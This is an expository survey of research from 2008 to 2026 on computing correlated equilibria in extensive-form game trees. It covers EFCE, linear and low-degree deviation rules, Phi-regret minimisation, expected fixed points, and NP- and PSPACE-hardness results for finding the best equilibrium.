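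The hundred-card game has an NFCE that uses at most 202 profiles, but a way to find those profiles is missing. Given a list of candidate profiles, a linear program of polynomial size can find weights on them that form an equilibrium or show that none exist, because the sequence form reduces "no other plan is better" to a short set of inequalities for each recommendation. For games of polynomial type, the ellipsoid run found the list, one profile per cut.

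Von Stengel and Forges showed in 2008 that, unless P equals NP, a polynomial number of inequalities cannot describe the set of correlated equilibria of a game tree, even with two players and no chance moves. Their result leaves open whether an algorithm can efficiently find a single equilibrium. If the deviations are restricted to those available under extensive-form correlated equilibrium, a polynomial number of multipliers is enough and the approach works.

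Proving the problem hard was also difficult, because any mixture of two correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium, so the solutions form a convex set. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, trace the open question to these two papers of 2008 and observe that the known techniques for proving PPAD-hardness do not work for convex solution sets. A hardness proof encodes another problem in a game so that a solution to that problem can be recovered from any equilibrium. If a mediator mixes many equilibria, it may be impossible to recover a solution from the mixture. For well over a decade, no known method was suited to either solving the problem efficiently or proving it hard.

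### Trees that are easy

Finding an NFCE is easy in two large classes of game trees, because a fast algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in both, and every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE.

The first class is two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Heads-up poker without a house fee is the standard example. Player 1 wants the strategy that does best against the opponent's best reply. In the sequence form, that reply minimises a linear function over a polytope with a short description. Duality turns the minimum into a maximum with one new unknown for each of the opponent's information sets, plus one. Player 1's whole problem then becomes a single linear program whose size is proportional to that of the tree. A second program of the same kind gives player 2's strategy. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and Koller and Megiddo's conversion turns them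 into a short list of plans for a mediator to draw from.

In these games a mediator cannot improve anyone's payoff. Suppose player 1 can guarantee an average of v without the mediator, and player 2 can hold player 1 to v. In a correlated equilibrium, player 1 must get at least v, since otherwise player 1 would do better by ignoring the mediator. For the same reason, player 2 must get at least −v. The payoffs add up to zero, so player 1 gets exactly v and player 2 gets exactly −v.

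The zero-sum condition is useful only for two players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who never moves and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The original players face the same strategic problem, so an algorithm for three-player zero-sum trees would solve all two-player trees.

The other easy class is trees with perfect information, in which the player to move always knows the position the game has reached, as in chess. Backward induction solves these games. It starts at the last decisions before the leaves, chooses the best action at each for the player who moves there, replaces the decision with the resulting payoffs, and moves up the tree, averaging at chance moves. Suppose Row moves first in Chicken and Column sees the move. If Row yields, Column dares, getting 7 instead of 6. If Row dares, Column yields, getting 2 instead of 0.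 Row therefore gets 2 from yielding and 7 from daring, and so dares. The mediator's list has one entry, in which Row dares and Column does the opposite of whatever Row does. The calculation visits each position once and works for any number of players.

Backward induction fails with hidden information because the best action at an information set depends on how likely each of its positions is. In the hundred-card game, whether player 2 should call depends on which cards player 1 bets with, which in turn depends on how often player 2 calls. Linear programming can handle this circular dependence if the payoffs are zero-sum. If they are not, even a tree with two players and a few rounds of hidden cards lies outside both easy classes, and no algorithm known by 2015, including the ellipsoid method, could find an NFCE for such trees in polynomial time.

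## 2008 to 2025: equilibria that allow fewer kinds of deviation

Researchers saw no way to compute an NFCE of a general game tree efficiently, so they turned to equilibria that rule out fewer kinds of deviation. In an NFCE, no deviation rule can be profitable. If only some rules must be unprofitable, more lotteries qualify, and one of them may be easier to compute. However, a player who can carry out one of the omitted rules may profit from it. Much of the work from 2008 to 2025 consisted of adding rules back and checking whether an equilibrium could still be computed in polynomial time.

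### Advice one move at a time

In the extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) of von Stengel and Forges, the mediator still draws a complete plan for every player before play begins, but reveals the recommended move for an information set only when the player reaches that set. A player who disobeys receives no further recommendations. The lottery is an EFCE if no player can gain by disobeying at any point.

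A small signalling game, of the kind von Stengel and Forges used, illustrates the effect of the delay. A student applies to a professor for a job. The student is good or bad with equal probability and knows which. The student sends signal X or Y. The signals have no meaning of their own and do not affect either player's payoff. The professor sees the signal but not the student's type, and accepts or rejects. The student's payoff is listed first.

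| | Professor accepts | Professor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good student** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Bad student** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Rejecting always gives the professor 6, while accepting a student of unknown type gives 5 on average. The professor will therefore accept only after a signal that raises the probability that the student is good to at least 0.6, and a bad student who knew of such a signal would send it too.

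Suppose the mediator tosses one coin to choose the good student's signal and a separate coin to choose the bad student's. The professor's plan is to accept after the good student's signal and reject after the other. Suppose the first coin gives X. A good student hears "X", sends it and gets 4. A bad student hears "X" or "Y" depending on the second coin, and learns nothing about the first coin from this. From the bad student's point of view, both signals are equally likely to be accepted, so there is no reason to disobey. If the professor sees X and hears "accept", the student is good with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, and accepting gives 20/3, about 6.67, against 6 for rejecting. If the professor sees Y and hears "reject", the student must be bad. Everyone obeys, and the average payoffs are 3.5 for the student and 6.5 for the professor.

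This lottery is an EFCE but not an NFCE. A student who receives the whole plan in advance, say "X if you are good, Y if you are bad", can infer that X leads to acceptance and will send X in either case.

No other lottery gets around this. Let g and b be the probabilities that the professor accepts a good student and a bad student. A bad student who knows the whole plan can always send the signal meant for a good one, so b ≥ g in any NFCE. The professor's average payoff is

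½ · [10g + 6(1 − g)] + ½ · 6(1 − b) = 6 + 2g − 3b,

which is at most 6 − b when b ≥ g. But the professor can secure 6 by rejecting everyone, so b must be 0, and then g is 0 too. In every NFCE of this game the professor rejects every student, and the payoffs are 0 and 6.

Every NFCE is also an EFCE, because a player who sees the whole plan at the start can make every deviation available to a player who receives the advice move by move. In the signalling game, some EFCEs are not NFCEs. To use these extra lotteries, a mediator must keep each piece of advice hidden until the player reaches the move it applies to. An online platform can do this easily, but a mediator who hands out sealed envelopes before the game has to trust the players not to open them early.

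### Why an EFCE is easy to find

Under these rules, a deviation begins at a trigger, which is an information set together with a move recommended there. The player obeys until the trigger occurs, then ignores the mediator and follows their own plan for the rest of the game. Any disobedience begins at a single trigger, and the gains from different triggers add up as the gains from separate swaps do in a table game. So it is enough to check each trigger by itself. Player 1 in the hundred-card game has only 200 triggers, two for each card.

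In a longer game, the player may have exponentially many continuations after a trigger, but only the best one matters, and linear inequalities can describe it. *Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time* (Huang and von Stengel, 2008) uses an extra unknown for each trigger and each later information set. This unknown stands for the best payoff available from there on and must be at least as large as the payoff from each move at that set. The obedience conditions then take only polynomially many inequalities, for any number of players. The program still has an unknown for each of exponentially many profiles, but the ellipsoid algorithm of Papadimitriou and Roughgarden can handle a program with few inequalities and a huge number of unknowns.

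That algorithm needs, for any choice of multipliers, independent strategies for the players that make the average gain zero. In a table game, each player's strategy comes from one Markov chain over all their pure strategies. In a tree, the algorithm can instead solve a small Markov chain at each information set, one after another, to get a probability for each move. These probabilities take little space to write down, even though they imply a distribution over exponentially many plans. The exact version by Jiang and Leyton-Brown then fixes one move at a time, information set by information set, because trying a player's complete plans one by one, as in a table game, would take exponential time. It again ends with an explicit list of profiles.

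For two-player game trees without chance moves, von Stengel and Forges described the entire set of EFCEs with polynomially many constraints, which also makes the best one easy to find.

### Choosing the set of deviation rules

Both concepts fit a general scheme. For each player i, choose a set Φᵢ of deviation rules. A distribution μ over profiles is a Φ-equilibrium if

Σ μ(s) · [uᵢ(φ(sᵢ), s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0 for every player i and every rule φ in Φᵢ.

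A Φ-equilibrium is defined like a correlated equilibrium, except that players can deviate only by the rules in Φ. If Φ contains every rule, the Φ-equilibria are the NFCEs, and if it contains only the trigger deviations, they are the EFCEs. Adding rules to Φ can only remove equilibria.

Three weaker concepts also belong in this group. In an agent-form correlated equilibrium, a separate agent with the player's payoffs moves at each information set, so no player can gain by changing a single move and leaving the rest of the plan unchanged. In a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium, each player decides before the game, and before seeing any recommendations, whether to follow the mediator throughout or play a fixed plan of their own, so Φ contains only constant rules. In the extensive-form coarse version, the player makes that decision at each information set, just before seeing the recommended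 move.

In the signalling game, the set of equilibria shrinks as Φ grows. Let the mediator correlate the two coins, so that the bad student's recommended signal is the accepted one with probability p instead of 1/2. The professor is willing to obey as long as p is at most 2/3. The student gets 2 + 3p on average from obeying, and 2.5 from ignoring the mediator and always sending X, which is accepted half the time. If Φ contains only constant rules, p therefore needs to be at least 1/6. In an EFCE, a bad student who hears "X" knows that X is accepted with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p, so p must be at least 1/2. If the student sees the whole plan, no value of p gives an equilibrium.

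### Linear rules

*Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2023) handled the next large set of rules after the EFCE, the linear ones. A linear rule multiplies a player's list of path probabilities by a fixed matrix that turns every valid strategy into a valid strategy. In a table game, linear rules include every possible rule, because a pure strategy is a list with a single 1 and each column of the matrix can send one pure strategy wherever the player likes. But in a tree, a plan has many 1s, and a linear rule has to process them separately and add up the results.

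Every trigger deviation is linear, but some linear deviations are not trigger deviations. In the signalling game, write a plan as (G, B), where G is the signal for a good student and B the signal for a bad one. The deviation that replaces (G, B) with (G, G) is linear because it copies the first entry over the second. The argument above uses no other deviation by the student, so the professor also rejects everybody in a linear correlated equilibrium. Farina and Pipis found a linear deviation that the trigger deviations do not cover in von Stengel and Forges's own signalling game, which proved that linear correlated equilibria form a strictly smaller set than EFCEs.

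The set of NFCEs is smaller still. Farina and Pipis used a computer search to find a game that shows this, but a three-card game is enough. Chance deals player 1 card 1, 2 or 3. Both players then choose 0 or 1 without seeing each other's choice, and player 2 doesn't see the card. Player 1 gets 1 for holding card 3 and matching player 2's choice, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 always gets 0. The mediator tosses a fair coin for each card to choose player 1's recommended move, and tells player 2 to play 0 if the recommended moves for cards 1 and 2 agree and 1 if they differ.

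With card 3, player 1 wins half the time by obeying the recommendation. None of the three recommendations alone carries information about player 2's move. A linear rule can only set the probability of playing 1 to a constant plus a weighted sum of the recommendations, so it also wins exactly half the time. But a player who knows the whole plan can compare the moves x₁ and x₂ recommended for cards 1 and 2 and win every time by playing x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. No matrix can represent this rule because it contains the product x₁x₂.

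To compute linear correlated equilibria, Farina and Pipis needed a short description of the matrices that turn valid strategies into valid strategies. They found one whose number of linear constraints grows with the square of the number of the player's moves, which avoids a separate condition for every pure strategy. At a decision with no later decisions below it, a matrix maps every strategy into a given polytope exactly when all its columns lie in that polytope. They proved that the column for a move that leads to further decisions can be set to zero, because the columns for the later moves can produce the same effect. Applying these two facts from the bottom of the tree up gives constraints for the whole matrix.

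Their algorithm has the players learn by repeating the game. A player's Φ-regret is how much more they would have earned by applying the best single rule in Φ to everything they played. If every player's Φ-regret averages at most ε per round, a mediator can pick a past round at random and recommend that each player repeat what they did in it. No player can then gain more than ε on average by applying a rule in Φ to the recommendations.

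In 2008, Geoffrey Gordon, Amy Greenwald and Casey Marks published a general recipe for keeping Φ-regret small. The learner keeps a current rule φ and plays a strategy x that φ leaves unchanged, so φ(x) = x. After each round's payoffs arrive, it updates φ with a standard method that does nearly as well over time as the best fixed rule. Since φ(x) = x, the learner earns exactly what φ would have earned, so it also does nearly as well as the best fixed rule, which means it has little Φ-regret. The recipe requires a subroutine for updating the rule within Φ and another for finding a fixed point. With linear rules, the learner uses their short description to update φ and a linear program to find x. The average regret after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/√T, with a factor that grows with the square of the number of moves.

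In experiments, when players minimised regret for linear rules, their regret for trigger deviations also fell towards zero. When they minimised only trigger regret, their linear regret fluctuated and did not appear to vanish. Farina and Pipis later extended the ellipsoid algorithm to linear rules, so that it finds exponentially precise equilibria in polynomial time for every game tree.

### Strategy sets without a short description

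The argument so far depends on the structure of a tree. In a routing game or a competition between firms, a player's strategies may form some other convex set, which the algorithm can access only through a subroutine. The subroutine checks whether a given point belongs to the set and, if not, returns a hyperplane that separates the point from the set. In *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games*, Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024) proved that under these conditions no efficient algorithm can always tell whether a linear map sends the set into itself. The short description of the allowed matrices is therefore unavailable, so the algorithm cannot update the rule in the standard way.

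Daskalakis and colleagues avoid checking whether the map is allowed. Their algorithm computes the map's fixed points, which is easy for a linear map, and looks for one inside the strategy set. If it finds one, it can continue as if the map were allowed, because the next step needs only the fixed point. If there is none, the map is not allowed, since by Brouwer's theorem every continuous map of the set into itself has a fixed point there. The algorithm then produces a linear inequality that the map violates and every allowed map satisfies. The ellipsoid method makes progress in either case. They call this subroutine a semi-separation oracle and use it to compute linear correlated equilibria in any convex game for which expected payoffs are easy to calculate. The same idea lets a learner keep linear regret small.

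### Expected fixed points

The recipe of Gordon and colleagues is harder to apply to nonlinear rules. Brouwer's theorem still guarantees that such a rule has a fixed point, but finding one is in general PPAD-hard. Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale had shown in 2007 that any efficient way of keeping Φ-regret small also yields an efficient way of finding approximate fixed points of the rules in Φ, so the difficulty seemed unavoidable.

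Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* that this argument assumes the learner plays a single point of the strategy polytope each round. A learner who plays a probability distribution over strategies needs only an expected fixed point of φ, which is a much weaker requirement. A distribution is an expected fixed point if the average of φ(x) − x is zero when x is drawn from it, so φ may move every individual strategy without changing their average. Payoffs are linear in the player's own strategy, so against any fixed play by the others, the player's expected gain from φ depends only on the average of φ(x) − x and is therefore zero. This zero expected gain is the only property of a fixed point that the recipe uses.

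For example, let a player's strategy be a number between 0 and 1, and let φ(x) = 1 − x². The only fixed point is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which is irrational. But φ swaps 0 and 1, so a player who picks each with probability 1/2 has an average strategy of 1/2 both before and after applying φ. This distribution is therefore an exact expected fixed point.

Finding an approximate one takes no ingenuity. Start from any point x₁, apply the rule again and again to get x₂ = φ(x₁), x₃ = φ(x₂) and so on up to x_L, then choose one of the L points at random. The average of φ(x) − x is

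[(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (φ(x_L) − x_L)] / L = (φ(x_L) − x₁)/L,

since everything in between cancels. The strategy set is bounded, so the error shrinks like 1/L. (If the rule applies only to pure strategies, the algorithm writes each point along the way as a mixture of pure strategies and applies the rule to those.)

Under perfect recall, a player normally loses nothing by randomising separately at each information set, which amounts to choosing a point of the polytope. With nonlinear rules, separate and joint randomisation are no longer equivalent. In the three-card game, a player can toss a separate coin for each of cards 1 and 2 or use one toss for both. The path probabilities are identical, but a rule that compares the moves for the two cards has a different effect in each case. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that a learner who must randomise separately at each information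 set faces a PPAD-hard problem even if the rules are only quadratic, but that the same problem is easy with full distributions. They had expected quadratic rules to be hard in either case.

### From quadratic rules to polynomial dimension

Expected fixed points made it possible to handle rules that combine several recommendations. Consider a game like the hundred-card one, where a player sees private information and then chooses once between two actions. Under these rules, player 1 may ask the mediator, one question at a time, what the plan recommends for up to k cards of player 1's choosing, and then decides what to do. With k = 1 this gives the linear rules, and with k = 100 it gives all rules. The rule that wins the three-card game needs k = 2. For general trees, Zhang and colleagues replace the questions with k mediators whom the player may consult at any time. Their learning algorithm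 takes about N^O(k)/ε² rounds in a tree of size N, which is polynomial for any fixed k.

They also treated rules that are low-degree polynomials in the recommendations, by showing that a player who can ask enough questions can imitate any such polynomial. In a tree, the number of questions needed grows with the tree's depth, so even for quadratic rules the bound is not polynomial if the tree is deep. It is useless for a lopsided tree with one very long branch.

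Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, removed the dependence on depth by counting parameters. Take a fixed list m(x) of numerical features of a strategy x, and let Φ contain every map of the form

φ(x) = K·m(x) + c

that sends the strategy set into itself, where the matrix K and the vector c may vary. If x has d coordinates and there are k′ features, K and c together have k = k′d + d entries, and k bounds the dimension of the family. The linear rules for player 1 in the hundred-card game have the hundred betting probabilities as features, so k = 10,100. For quadratic rules, add the 4,950 products of two different recommendations, which gives 5,050 features and k = 505,100. Polynomials of any fixed degree have a dimension that is polynomial in d.

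For every such family, they compute an approximate Φ-equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of players, k and log(1/ε), provided that expected payoffs are easy to calculate, as they are in game trees. Like Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm, theirs searches for a combination of rules that would rule out every equilibrium. It uses expected fixed points to show that each candidate fails.

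At this precision, applying the rule repeatedly is too slow, because an error of 2^(−N) would take about 2^N repetitions. Zhang and colleagues instead run a second ellipsoid search inside the first. To find an expected fixed point of φ, they search for a direction y in which φ moves every strategy x forward by at least some small fixed amount. No such direction exists, because φ(x) is also a strategy and cannot lie further along y than the strategy x that already lies furthest in that direction. For each y it tries, the ellipsoid method records this x and moves on to another y. After polynomially many tries, the recorded strategies together rule out every direction, and linear programming duality supplies weights on them under which φ(x) − x averages to nearly zero.

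With φ(x) = 1 − x², only the directions y = 1 and y = −1 need testing. For y = 1 the furthest strategy is x = 1, which φ moves to 0. For y = −1 it is x = 0, which φ moves to 1. Putting equal weight on 0 and 1 cancels the two moves and gives the coin toss from before.

If φ sends the x recorded by the inner search outside the strategy set, then φ is not an allowed rule, and x also gives the inequality that removes it from the outer search. This extends the semi-separation oracle from linear maps to nonlinear ones. The algorithm therefore never has to decide whether a nonlinear map is allowed, which would be intractable in general.

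Zhang and colleagues also gave a learning algorithm that needs poly(k)/ε² rounds. They proved that for some families, when ε is small enough, any learner needs at least on the order of √k rounds. The dimension k therefore measures how hard it is to learn against an adversary, up to the exponent. The paper left open whether dimension also limits computation by other methods.

### Every rule at once

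None of these families contains every rule, so a lottery can be an equilibrium for one of them and still be far from an NFCE. A hundred-card version of the three-card game is an example. The mediator tosses a coin for each card, and player 2's recommended move depends on whether the number of 1s among the first 99 moves is even or odd. Player 1 wants to match player 2 only when holding card 100. Any 98 of the first 99 moves carry no information about player 2's move, so every polynomial rule of degree 98 or less wins half the time, while the rule that counts the 1s among all 99 always wins. An algorithm for quadratic rules could therefore return this lottery and be correct.

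The algorithm can still protect against that one counting rule if "is the number of 1s odd?" is added to the list of features, which raises their number from 5,050 to 5,051. More generally, as Anagnostides and colleagues point out, any finite collection of rules forms a family whose dimension is at most the number of rules times d. A polynomial-time algorithm can thus handle any polynomial number of rules, however complicated, as long as they are easy to evaluate.

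The difficulty comes from requiring one lottery to withstand all of them. For each non-empty subset S of the hundred cards, consider the rule "with card 1, bet exactly when the plan recommends a bet on an odd number of cards in S". There are 2^100 − 1 such subsets, and the corresponding yes-or-no functions are linearly independent, so any family of the form K·m(x) + c that contains all these rules needs at least 2^100 − 1 features. By November 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues could list the Φ-equilibrium problem for game trees as solved for polynomial dimension and open for the set of all rules. (For games with concave payoffs in place of linear ones, even the polynomial-dimensional case becomes harder at exponential precision.)

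Adding deviation rules one at a time might lead to an NFCE, but each new equilibrium may be vulnerable to another rule, and no known argument shows that the process ends after polynomially many steps. The process computes an equilibrium for the quadratic rules, finds the rule that gains most against it, adds that rule to the family and repeats. Each step takes polynomial time while the family stays small. The algorithm explicitly lists the plans that each player might hear, so working backwards through the tree finds the best reply to each.

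## 2008 to 2026: finding the best correlated equilibrium

The algorithms for EFCEs and their relatives return some equilibrium, but the mediator cannot choose which one. In the signalling game, such an algorithm could return the lottery that gives the student 3.5 and the professor 6.5, or the equilibrium in which the professor rejects everyone, which gives the student 0 and the professor 6. A mediator who cares about the outcome wants the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The yes-or-no version of this task is the threshold problem: given a game and a number, decide whether some equilibrium has a total payoff of at least that number.

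For a game written as a table, the linear program can maximise the total payoff, so finding the best correlated equilibrium is as easy as finding any. In games with short descriptions, finding the best one can be harder. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden gave an ellipsoid method that finds a correlated equilibrium of any polymatrix or congestion game in polynomial time, but they also proved that finding the best one in those games is NP-hard.

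### A formula inside a game

Von Stengel and Forges proved in 2008 that the threshold problem for NFCEs of game trees is NP-hard. They used satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables makes every clause in a list true. In a clause such as "x or not y", the literals are x and "not y".

The proof is easiest to follow in a version with a chance move and two players who always receive the same payoff. Chance picks one of the m clauses at random. Player 1 sees the clause and names one of its literals. Player 2 learns only which variable the literal contains, and sets that variable to true or false. Both players get 1 if this makes the literal true, and 0 otherwise.

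A plan for player 2 is an assignment to all the variables. If some assignment satisfies the formula, player 1 can name a true literal in every clause, and both players always get 1. This is the highest possible payoff, so the pair of plans is an equilibrium. If no assignment satisfies the formula, every pair of plans fails on at least one of the m clauses, and no lottery over plans can give either player an expected payoff above 1 − 1/m. With the three clauses "x", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", every assignment fails on one clause, so each player can get at most 2/3. An algorithm that could tell whether some equilibrium gives each player 1 could therefore decide satisfiability. Von Stengel and Forges showed that for NFCEs the problem stays NP-hard for two players even without chance moves.

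But some equilibrium of this game can be found quickly. The players start with any two plans and take turns switching to a best reply. Player 1 names a true literal in every clause that has one, and player 2 gives each variable the value that makes more of the named literals true. Each switch that helps raises the common payoff by at least 1/m, so after at most m of them neither player can improve. The result is a Nash equilibrium and so an NFCE. Its payoff may be less than 1 even when the formula is satisfiable, so a payoff below 1 doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable. The reduction encodes the formula only in the best equilibria, but a proof that finding any equilibrium is hard would have to encode a hard problem in all of them.

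### Two players and a table of joint probabilities

For two players, the best EFCE is sometimes easy to find. The method of von Stengel and Forges replaces the lottery over profiles with a table of joint probabilities. Each entry pairs a move of player 1 with a move of player 2, and gives the probability that the mediator's plans include both moves and all the earlier moves each player must make to reach their own. A pair needs an entry only if the information sets where the two moves are made lie on a common path through the tree. The table also has entries for each player's moves alone. In the hundred-card game, player 1 has 200 moves and player 2 has two, so the table has 201 × 3 = 603 entries, while the lottery covers 2^101 profiles.

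The total payoff and the obedience conditions of an EFCE are linear in these entries. For any fixed move of player 2, the entries for player 1's moves at an information set must also add up to the entry for player 1's previous move, and the same holds with the players exchanged. Von Stengel and Forges proved that in a two-player tree without chance moves, every nonnegative table that satisfies these equations and has total probability 1 comes from some lottery. A linear program of polynomial size therefore finds the best EFCE.

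Chance moves can break this. Suppose a coin toss is visible only to player 1, who then goes left or right. Player 2 sees the direction but not the coin, and also goes left or right. Player 1 has a move for heads and one for tails, and player 2 has a reply to left and a reply to right. Consider a table in which each of these four is left or right with probability 1/2. Player 1's move for heads always agrees with both of player 2's replies, while the move for tails always agrees with the reply to left and always differs from the reply to right. Every sum comes out correctly, but no lottery produces this table, because player 2's two replies would have to be the same to fit the move for heads and different to fit the move for tails. A linear program over such tables could return an optimum that no mediator can carry out.

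*Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2020) gives a condition that prevents such conflicts. For each player, take any two information sets that follow the same earlier move by that player (or no move). Of the four pairs that combine one of player 1's sets with one of player 2's, at most two may have both sets on a common path. Farina and Sandholm call a game that meets this condition triangle-free, and the condition can be checked in polynomial time. In the coin game, all four pairs have both sets on a common path. If player 2 also sees the coin, player 1's move after heads no longer shares a path with any of player 2's replies after tails, and the conflict disappears.

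Every two-player game in which both players see all the chance moves is triangle-free. Some games with private chance moves are too, including the hundred-card game, where player 2 has only one information set. In a triangle-free game, Farina and Sandholm can fill in the table step by step, splitting each entry among the moves that follow it or adding up entries that are already there. All corners of the resulting polytope then consist of 0s and 1s, unlike the impossible table for the coin game, which has many entries of 1/2. Each corner is a pair of pure strategies. Every table is a mixture of corners, so it comes from a lottery over such pairs.

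They tested the method on Goofspiel, a card game in which two players secretly bid cards from their hands for prize cards that everyone can see. With three cards each, they solved the linear program for 1,000 different weightings of the two players' payoffs to map all the payoffs that an EFCE can reach. With five cards each, the game has about 1.2 million information sets and the table has 36 million entries. A commercial solver needed about 200 gigabytes of memory, 90 minutes of preparation and more than 20 minutes for each iteration. With a learning algorithm, the largest possible gain from deviating fell to 0.01 in four minutes and to 0.0001 in 110 minutes. However, the learning algorithm finds an EFCE that may not be the best one. Finding the best would require running it repeatedly with different lower bounds on the payoff, which they had not tried.

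The same tables work for coarse equilibria. In a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to obey before hearing any advice. Andrea Celli, Stefano Coniglio and Nicola Gatti showed in 2019 that the best such equilibrium can be found in polynomial time for two players without chance moves, but is NP-hard to find with them. Farina and Sandholm extended the polynomial-time result to triangle-free games, for both normal-form and extensive-form coarse correlated equilibria. Stochastic games are described by a graph of states instead of a tree. For stochastic games in which players take turns, *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) gives an algorithm that finds an approximately optimal EFCE in time that grows only polylogarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

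None of this makes the best NFCE easy to find, even in the smallest of these classes. The table records how pairs of moves, one from each player, are correlated, but a player who knows a whole plan can draw inferences from all its moves at once.

### Short proofs for every notion but one

Finding the best EFCE is NP-hard in games with private chance moves or more than two players. Cheval and colleagues showed in 2025 that the threshold problem is in NP, and therefore NP-complete, for EFCEs, agent-form equilibria, the coarse versions of both, and normal-form coarse equilibria.

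A lottery's payoffs, and whether it is an EFCE, depend on a limited set of probabilities. The first kind is, for each leaf, the probability that the recommendations lead all players there, leaving chance aside. The second kind is, for each leaf and each point where a player could have disobeyed on the way to it, the probability that the mediator gave that player the disobeyed advice while the others' advice leads to the leaf. Let R be the number of these probabilities, which is polynomial in the size of the tree. Each profile of pure strategies gives a list of R numbers, all 0 or 1, and a lottery gives the weighted average of its profiles' lists. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of points in R dimensions is also a weighted average of at most R + 1 of them. So for every EFCE there is another with at most R + 1 profiles, the same payoffs and the same gains from disobedience. Those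 profiles are a short proof that a good EFCE exists, since a verifier can compute suitable weights for them with a linear program.

An NFCE depends on far more numbers because it needs separate conditions for each complete plan a player might hear, and there may be 2^100 such plans.

Allowing fewer deviations does not always make the best equilibrium easier to find, as the agent-form equilibrium shows. Von Stengel and Forges had asked how hard it is to find the best agent-form equilibrium in two-player games without chance moves, where finding the best EFCE is easy. Cheval and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof uses a game in which a spoiler either ends the game or picks a clause of a formula and then a literal in it. The other player learns only which variable the literal contains and sets it to true or false. If the spoiler ends the game or the literal is true,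 the spoiler gets −1 and the other player gets 2. Otherwise both get 0.

An equilibrium has a total payoff of 1 only if every play ends in (−1, 2). If an assignment satisfies the formula, the mediator recommends it to the other player and tells the spoiler to end the game, but to pick a true literal if a clause ever comes up. An agent-form deviation changes only one move, so a spoiler who picks a clause instead of ending the game still plays the recommended literal and gets −1. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, every recommended assignment makes the spoiler's planned literal false in some clause. At least one clause then has a positive chance of giving the spoiler 0, and the spoiler gains by picking it. Under an EFCE the spoiler could also switch to a different literal, so satisfying the formula would not be enough to prevent deviation.

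### Making a player know too much

For NFCEs, Cheval and colleagues proved that the threshold problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of players can grow with the input. They reduced from the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether a quantified formula, such as "for every x there is a y that differs from x", is true.

The game has an assignment player, who chooses a value for each variable, and a formula player. The formula is a list of terms joined by "or", where each term is a list of literals joined by "and", and the formula player names one term. There is also one sceptic for each variable that comes with "for every". Chance picks one test at random. In each test the assignment player sets a single variable, knowing which variable it is but not which test is under way. Each test produces a score of 0 or 1:

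- In a compatibility test, the formula player names a term without knowing which variable chance has picked. The score is 1 unless the term contains the opposite of the assigned literal.
- In a knowledge test, a sceptic states the value of a variable that comes earlier in the formula than the sceptic's own. The score is 1 if the value is right.
- In a doubt test, a sceptic either passes, which scores 1, or bets on the value of the sceptic's own variable. A bet scores 0 and pays the sceptic 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

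The active players' payoffs come only from these bets. A dummy player who never moves receives whatever makes the total payoff equal to the score. The threshold is 1 for every formula.

The mediator's profiles reach an average score of 1 only if they pass every test with certainty. The formula player's term must fit the whole assignment, so the assignment makes the formula true. Each sceptic's plan must contain the correct values of all earlier variables, and each sceptic must be willing not to bet. Since the mediator hands over the whole plan before the game, a sceptic can use the answers meant for the knowledge tests to decide whether to bet. The sceptic will decline only if their own variable is equally likely to be true or false given all the earlier values.

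The sentence "for every x there is a y that differs from x" is true. The mediator tosses a coin for x and gives y the opposite value. The sceptic for x knows no earlier variable and passes, because a bet would win only half the time. The score is 1. The sentence with the order reversed, "there is a y such that every x differs from it", is false. The sceptic for x now has to know y. If the mediator always makes x the opposite of y, the sceptic wins every bet. If x is a fair coin toss given y, then x equals y half the time, and then no term fits. So no NFCE has a score of 1.

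An EFCE could score 1 here even though the formula is false. The mediator tosses a coin for y and makes x the opposite. In a doubt test the sceptic hears only "pass" and never learns the advice about y, which is given only in a knowledge test. The proof therefore depends on the NFCE mediator telling each player their whole strategy before play begins.

If k variables are quantified by "for every", all 2^k combinations of their values must occur with equal probability, so the mediator's list needs at least 2^k profiles. No equivalent equilibrium has a shorter list. Cheval and colleagues asked whether this exponential length might also prevent a polynomial-time algorithm for finding any NFCE. The same game has another equilibrium with only one profile, which suggests that it does not. In that profile, the assignment player sets every variable to true and every sceptic bets on true. The sceptics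 win all their bets, and the other players get the same payoff whatever they do. Every other game tree also has some NFCE with a short list.

### Harder than the best Nash equilibrium

In table games, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium, because the threshold problem for Nash equilibria is NP-complete with two players and ∃ℝ-complete with three or more. The class ∃ℝ ("existential theory of the reals") contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE.

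Cheval and colleagues found the opposite order in game trees, where finding the best NFCE is harder than finding the best Nash equilibrium unless ∃ℝ equals PSPACE. The threshold problem is PSPACE-hard for NFCEs but stays ∃ℝ-complete for Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so one unknown probability for each move describes everything they do. Each payoff is a polynomial in these unknowns, and a backward calculation through each player's information sets reduces the condition that no other plan does better to a short list of inequalities. The best NFCE has at least as high a payoff as the best Nash equilibrium, but the mediator may need an exponentially long lottery to achieve it.

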